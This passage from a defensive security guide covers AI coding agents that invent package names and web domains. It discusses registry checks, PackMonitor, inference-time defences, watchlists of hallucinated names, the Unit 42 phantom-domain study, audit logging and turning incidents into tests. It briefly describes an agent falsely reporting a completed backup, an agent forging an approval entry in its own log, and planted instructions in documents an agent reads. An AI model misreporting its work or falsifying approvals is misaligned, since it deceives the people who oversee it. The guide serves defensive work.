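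All ten flags pointed to two packages, each with a probability of about 30%. Hillah and colleagues stress that neither is known to be malicious and both may be legitimate young projects. The test shows that the detector flags unusual packages, but it doesn't show whether the detector can identify attacks.

Checking a package's age helps against an attacker who has just registered a name. It wouldn't have stopped any of Schipper's four packages, which are all years old. For those, the firm could compare the registry's description with the reason the agent gave for the install. For example, the two clearly don't match if the registry describes a tool that searches memory and the agent wanted a framework for language models. However, an attacker can copy a description, so a match is weak evidence that a package is safe.

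The same checks apply to other actions, although the records differ:

| Action | Does it exist? | Who owns it? | How old is it? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | Registry entry | Maintainer named on the project's official site | First and latest release | Approved package list |
| Clone a repository | Hosting site | Account named on the project's official site | Account creation date | Approved address list, or the developer |
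| Send data to a web address | DNS record | The service's own documentation | Registration date of the domain | Approved destination list |
| Delete rows | Table and number of rows | Team and environment label | Time of the last tested backup | Approval for this table that is still valid |

A separate program has to get these answers from the records, not from the agent's text, and it should do so immediately before the action. If it checks a package on Monday and the build server installs a newer version on Tuesday, the check covered different code. The firm can prevent this by recording the exact version and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and setting the installer to reject anything that doesn't match.

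Build configurations also need checking. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, asked four older models for configurations for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Depending on the model, between 70% and 96% of the plugins named could not be found. Newer models may do better, but a firm that checks only pip and npm commands would miss these names.

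### Preventing the invented name

PackMonitor, built by Liu and colleagues, stops a model from writing an invented package name. A parser checks the output for a pip install command inside a code block. Once it detects one, PackMonitor allows only tokens that could still form a name on its list.

Suppose the list held only two packages, requests and rich. Once the model had written "r", PackMonitor would set the score of every token that could not lead to either name to minus infinity, so its probability would be zero. It would let the name end only when it was complete. The real list had 706,618 packages, which PackMonitor compiles in advance into a map of permitted next characters. Compiling the map takes over four seconds, but loading the stored copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

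PackMonitor cut invented package names in install commands to zero across five open models. Because its design makes such names impossible, the test mainly confirms that the software works. Generation took 7% to 28% longer. The paper reports a delay of 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer, but its results show 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. HumanEval scores didn't change, but this is weak evidence that PackMonitor does no harm, since HumanEval's short problems rarely call for an install command.

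The guarantee has limits:

- It depends on a complete and current list, and an attacker's package joins the list as soon as the firm refreshes its copy of the registry.
- The tested version covers only pip install commands in chat answers, not lists of required packages or whole agent tasks.
- It needs control over how the model picks tokens, which many online services don't provide.
- When it blocks an invented name, the model may settle on a real but unsuitable package, such as the memory-searching haystack.

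Liu and colleagues say the firm can use its approved packages as the list. This would deal with the first problem and reduce the last.

### Other defences during generation

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, published in August 2026, compares seven methods on eight small open models and four programming languages. With no defence, an average of 29.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. Retrieval, which searches a registry's package descriptions and adds the results to the prompt, lowered the share to 18.1%. Always choosing the most probable token lowered it to 25.6%, as did having the model criticise and revise its answer up to five times. A method that compares different layers of the model raised it to 38.0%.

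The effect of retrieval differed greatly between languages, which the averages don't show. Retrieval worked well for Python and Ruby, but it made JavaScript results worse for seven of the eight models, by 12.7 percentage points on average across all eight. According to the paper's abstract, retrieval improved results in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show 24. Either way, the firm would have to test retrieval in each language it uses.

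The paper also measured whether the recommended packages suited the task, because a model can lower its rate of invented packages by recommending very little. Choosing the most probable token at each step gave the best balance between avoiding invented packages and recommending suitable ones, and it requires no extra computation.

When the researchers asked for fabricated packages by name, the rates without defenses rose to between 46.6% and 92.5%. Retrieval or self-revision gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. The best result was still 11.4%, so an agent that reads hostile text also needs a separate check on what it installs.

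Another approach is to ask the model whether the packages it recommends exist. In Li and Gao's version, GPT-4o-mini lists the packages in its answer, says yes or no to each in a separate question, and then rewrites the code using only those it confirmed. This reduced the share of invented packages from 7.58% (146 of 1,925) to 3.63% (57 of 1,569). Simply telling the model not to recommend nonexistent packages reduced it to 6.43%.

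The confirmation method halves the rate, but it requires several more model calls and leaves the developer with 18% fewer packages. It also doesn't include a registry lookup. Li and Gao used registry lookups to identify the 57 invented packages that remained, so a lookup before installation would have caught all of them for less money.

A second model may be no better than the first at judging an output. In *Names Can Hurt*, whenever a small Llama model kept producing suspicious names, the software passed the request to a larger Llama model, which fixed only 14 of 85 cases. The paper recommends using a model from a different family, although models from different families invent some of the same names.

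The results below come from different models and requests, so the rates can't rank the methods.

| Method | Invented names, before and after | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor | 3.3–8.4% → 0% | 7–28% more time and control of token choice | Real packages that are wrong or hostile |
| Retrieval | 29.7% → 18.1% | A search for each request and an index to maintain | Made JavaScript worse |
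| Most probable token | 29.7% → 25.6% | None | Inventions the model repeats |
| Self-revision | 29.7% → 25.6% | Up to five revisions | The model may not recognise its mistake |
| Confirming each package | 7.5% → 3.6% | One question per package, plus two more calls | The model answers from memory |
| Lookup before installing | Blocks every missing name | One query per package | Names that somebody has registered |

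The approved package list is still probably the firm's best first choice. It works with any model, and if the build server also uses it, it covers package names from project files and copied skills. The other methods can then reduce blocked installs, which matters because developers who hit too many will ask for exceptions.

### Failed lookups and watchlists

When the agent requests a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns an error. A missing domain produces a similar error from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. The firm can collect both kinds of error by sending the agent's traffic through its own package proxy and DNS server. Some errors will come from typing mistakes, expired domains or brief outages. After removing these, the firm has a list of names its agent invented, without having used a model to judge anything.

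The firm can put these names on a watchlist and look each one up daily. If someone has registered a name since the last check, the software should block it, alert a person and search the logs for any attempt to use it after that. In Churilov's study, people registered about 1% of invented package names within six months. At that rate, a watchlist of 1,000 names would produce about ten alerts in six months. Most might be harmless, but someone could inspect all ten packages by hand.

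A watchlist covers only names the firm has already seen. If an attacker registers a name before the agent first uses it, the lookup succeeds and the firm never adds the name to the list. Adding names from the evaluation and red-team exercises narrows this gap. Like the red team's list of invented addresses, the watchlist should stay private.

### The phantom domain study

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026, applies this idea to web domains on a much larger scale. The researchers used software to write 685,339 prompts about the websites and online services of 913 brands and ran them on two small commercial models at three temperatures. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses.

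Of these, 809,455 (37.28%) did not exist. Threat databases flagged another 13,229 (0.61%) as malicious, two-thirds of them for malware. The researchers put about 250,000 unregistered domains on a watchlist and followed new registrations. They prioritized domains that a model produced even at low temperature or that both models produced. Semantic entropy does the reverse, treating agreement between answers as a sign of lower risk.

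Unit 42 reports that it predicted malicious domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them, though the cases it dates range from 23 to 51 days. In one case, the models produced a domain on 8 March 2026 that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered it on 31 March, and Unit 42 noticed the same day. The attacker set up a fake shop there that collected payment details. In the 51-day case, the site imitated a postal service and offered a malicious Android app.

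These cases show that a watchlist can give early warning of phishing sites that have no bad reputation yet. It is unclear whether hallucination caused any of them. Unit 42's parent company sells the protection that the article recommends, so its broader claims need testing.

Unit 42 found that 37.28% of the addresses the models produced did not exist. This rate doesn't describe ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. About half of the non-existent addresses are invented pages on real domains, which an outsider can't register. Another 39.5% are invented subdomains (the part before the main name), which the article places under existing domains. Only 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, have a wholly invented domain, which is 4% of all the addresses produced. Li and Gao, who used programmers' questions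 and older models, found that 1.7% to 3.4% of domains did not exist.

The total of 250,000 domains seems inconsistent with the breakdown. If only 87,630 addresses have an unregistered main domain, they can't contain 250,000 different ones. The subdomain group may also include addresses whose main domain was invented, which would explain the total but contradict the article's description of the group. One of the postal cases has this form, with "admin." in front of a domain that nobody had registered at the time. Until Unit 42 publishes the list or a clearer count, the number of domains that attackers could register remains uncertain.

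If a model produces the same domain that a criminal used, that doesn't show the criminal consulted a model, because anyone imitating a postal service can easily think of adding "app" to its name. In the marketplace case, session records show that the attacker built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant. Unit 42 also concludes that the domain came from a model's prediction, but the records it describes concern the site's code, not the choice of name.

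In an older case, however, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025, 11 months before the models produced it. Unit 42 takes this as proof that the name was predictable. It was, but apparently a person could predict it too. The case also contradicts the article's statement that both models came out before the malicious domains were registered, because one of the models dates from June 2025.

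A large watchlist will also match some registrations by chance. The article doesn't report how many of its domains people registered, or how many of those were harmless. A fair test would compare the listed domains with equally plausible brand names that the models did not produce, much as Churilov compared published package names with unpublished ones. If attackers registered the models' domains more often, hallucination would be a better explanation than coincidence.

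The article doesn't identify anyone who reached a malicious site because a model supplied the address. The 13,229 flagged addresses show that models sometimes recommend dangerous sites, but those sites already existed, so many of the addresses may come from training data rather than being hallucinated. The danger to the firm is similar either way, and a list of approved destinations would block both kinds of address.

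### What to record

When a watchlisted name appears on a registry or a table disappears, the firm has to work out what the agent did, perhaps months earlier. The log in *Names Can Hurt* is a reasonable starting point. For every attempt, it stores an identifier, the time, the model, the prompt, the number of retries, the packages found, the verdict on each, and the full answer. It also links each attempt by the second model to the original request. An agent that can delete data needs more:

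| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Request number, shared by every later step and build | Did an overnight install come from this answer? |
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Did an update change the behaviour? |
| Everything the agent read, including skills and web pages | Did a document contain the false name or a planted instruction? |
| Exact tool call and the account it used | What did the agent try to do, and with which permissions? |
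| Unedited result of the call | Did the tool fail, or did the agent misreport it? |
| Registry or DNS answer, with the time | Did the name exist at that moment, and who owned it? |
| Package version, hash and download address | Which code ran? |
| Approval number, scope and expiry time | Did a person approve this action on this table? |
| Alerts, and what the reviewer decided | Did the monitor miss the problem, or did somebody dismiss it? |
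| Changes outside the agent, such as new access settings | Did a person act on the advice? |

The software around the agent should write this log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. Otherwise the agent could record a false statement that the user has approved, and that entry could later be used as evidence of the approval.

Complete logs will contain passwords and customer data. The firm should remove secrets before storage, restrict who can read the rest and delete full conversations after a set period. It can keep the invented names and their dates for much longer. The name react-codeshift was available for three months before Eriksen claimed it, so a log kept for only 30 days would be little help in tracing a similar case.

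### Turning a finding into a test

Suppose the log shows that the agent reported a finished backup after the connection to the storage server had dropped. The security team can turn this into an evaluation case:

1. Rebuild the situation on a test system, with invented data in place of the customer's.
2. Remove details one at a time until only those that trigger the failure remain.
3. Write the rule for failure, which here is a report of success without a completed job in the backup log.
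4. Run the case repeatedly on the version that failed, to confirm that the test can detect the problem.
5. Add a matching case in which the backup works, as in the behavioural evaluation.
6. Repair the system, then run both cases again with some new variations.
7. Keep the cases in the fixed set that the firm runs after every change of model, instructions or tools.

These cases, like reruns of failed requests, belong in a separate count from the ordinary failure rate. If the agent fails only once in 50 attempts, one clean run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, the team would need about 150 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that case is now below 2%.

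False alarms are also worth keeping as tests for the monitor. Two good examples are a correct Ember import and a developer's own unpublished tool, because a new rule that blocks either will immediately annoy developers. When reviewers dismiss an alert, they should log the reason with the decision so that somebody can later turn it into a test without guessing.
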